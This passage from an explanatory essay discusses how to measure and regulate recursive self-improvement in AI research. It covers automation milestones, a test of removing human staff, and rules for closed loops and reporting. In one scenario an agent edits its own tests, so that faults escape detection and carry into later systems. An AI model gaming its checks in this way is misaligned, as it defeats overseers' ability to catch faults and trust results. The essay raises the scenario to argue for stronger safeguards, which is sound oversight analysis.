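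In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. So crossing such a threshold is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe is likely.

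虎嗅网 criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches for starting from what a model can do and how much harm it might cause, without separately controlling the steps of the improvement loop. The criticism is fair, though limited, because a pace threshold can show that research has sped up but not whether an AI can now change its own tests.

### How much would progress slow without the humans?

Cotra has suggested a more direct measure of how much the humans matter. In Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, she calls AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She admits that the 25% is fairly arbitrary. She also describes three milestones, with full automation falling somewhat beyond parity:

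- **Adequacy:** AI can make at least some progress with no humans.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would speed progress up.

The losses from removing humans and from removing AI don't have to add up to 100%, because humans and AI make each other more productive. In Cotra's farming analogy, removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would sit idle.

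In April 2026, she thought that AI research probably hadn't reached even adequacy, and that agents left alone would get badly stuck within weeks. That is compatible with her later estimate that AI makes researchers about ten times as productive, because a tool can greatly raise people's output without being able to do the whole job alone, as tractors have in farming.

The result depends heavily on how long the trial lasts. If the bug-fixing team went home after starting its loop, and the loop didn't need approval, all twenty rounds would run at full speed. But over a year, progress might stop, because nobody would replace the worn-out bugs or notice that customers wanted something else. Any result should therefore be reported with the length of the trial.

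Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because no company is likely to fire its researchers to test for it. But a company could keep people out of one project for a month and compare it with a similar, normally staffed project. This would be much more informative than asking staff how useful AI is.

The removal test measures how much people contribute to progress, not their authority. A safety reviewer who blocks one dangerous release a year doesn't speed up research and probably slows it, so removing her would look like an improvement. A rule that keeps reviewers would matter most at supremacy, when a company would gain speed by removing those who remain.

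### Which loops need stronger safeguards?

More autonomy can make a loop more dangerous, because people may notice problems later than they otherwise would or have no chance to stop them. But the danger also depends on what the loop improves and what it can reach. An unsupervised loop that corrects spelling on a sealed computer is much less worrying than one that builds better hacking tools with a person approving every round.

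Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writes that crossing the threshold of recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself. The fear is that humans will lack control when AI agents act against their wishes. Narayanan similarly thinks people don't need to take part in every task, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points. He sees the human bottleneck as a good thing and would aim regulation at the fully closed loop, which he considers a more important and practical target than computing power or superintelligence. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, because people might be unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

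A rule against closed loops would still need to define "closed". Otherwise, a company could formally keep the loop open by having one person approve everything within seconds.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on where to draw such lines. It announced the project in August 2026 together with the Future of Life Institute, with a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson proposes separating routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and identifying which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The team's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on what it should look like.

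Starting from configurations seems better than starting from levels, because a configuration can include what the AI may change as well as who approves the changes. Suppose two loops both select variants without human review. In one, the tests are on a separate computer and a person checks the result before anyone uses it. In the other, the agent can edit its tests, and each winner immediately becomes the basis of the next system. Both loops have the same selection level, but the second needs much stronger safeguards because the agent could change the tests that would have caught a fault, and the fault could then pass into later systems.

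### What a level can add to a rule

Autonomy levels are useful in rules mainly for triggering duties that should grow as people hand over more control. 虎嗅网, for example, calls for companies to carry liability insurance that matches their level, keep logs that nobody can alter, and give outside organisations real access to their models. These duties make sense even when an improvement loop is slow, because inspectors still need records of what it did and why.

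Autonomy level and pace of improvement should be separate triggers for inspection, and either should be enough. A regulator that checked only levels would focus on the unsupervised bug-fixing loop and overlook the supervised one, which improves faster. The level trigger is still needed because the unsupervised loop could otherwise run for months without anyone outside knowing that it had no reviewer.

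For the supervised loop, a useful report might say:

- **Level:** selection level 2, meaning that software chooses but needs approval each time.
- **Pace:** one round a day and 1.5 more bugs repaired per round, compared with the team's rate before it used AI.
- **Cause:** how much of any speedup the team credits to AI, with the evidence.
- **Reach:** the agent can edit its prompts and tools but not its tests, and has no access to customers' systems.
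- **Control:** who can stop the loop, how long stopping it takes, and how many variants the lead has rejected.

The line about cause is the one a company is most likely to want to keep secret, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. A regulator could require the full evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusions. Mowshowitz similarly suggests, for METR's assessment, that the US Congress should demand to see the unredacted report.
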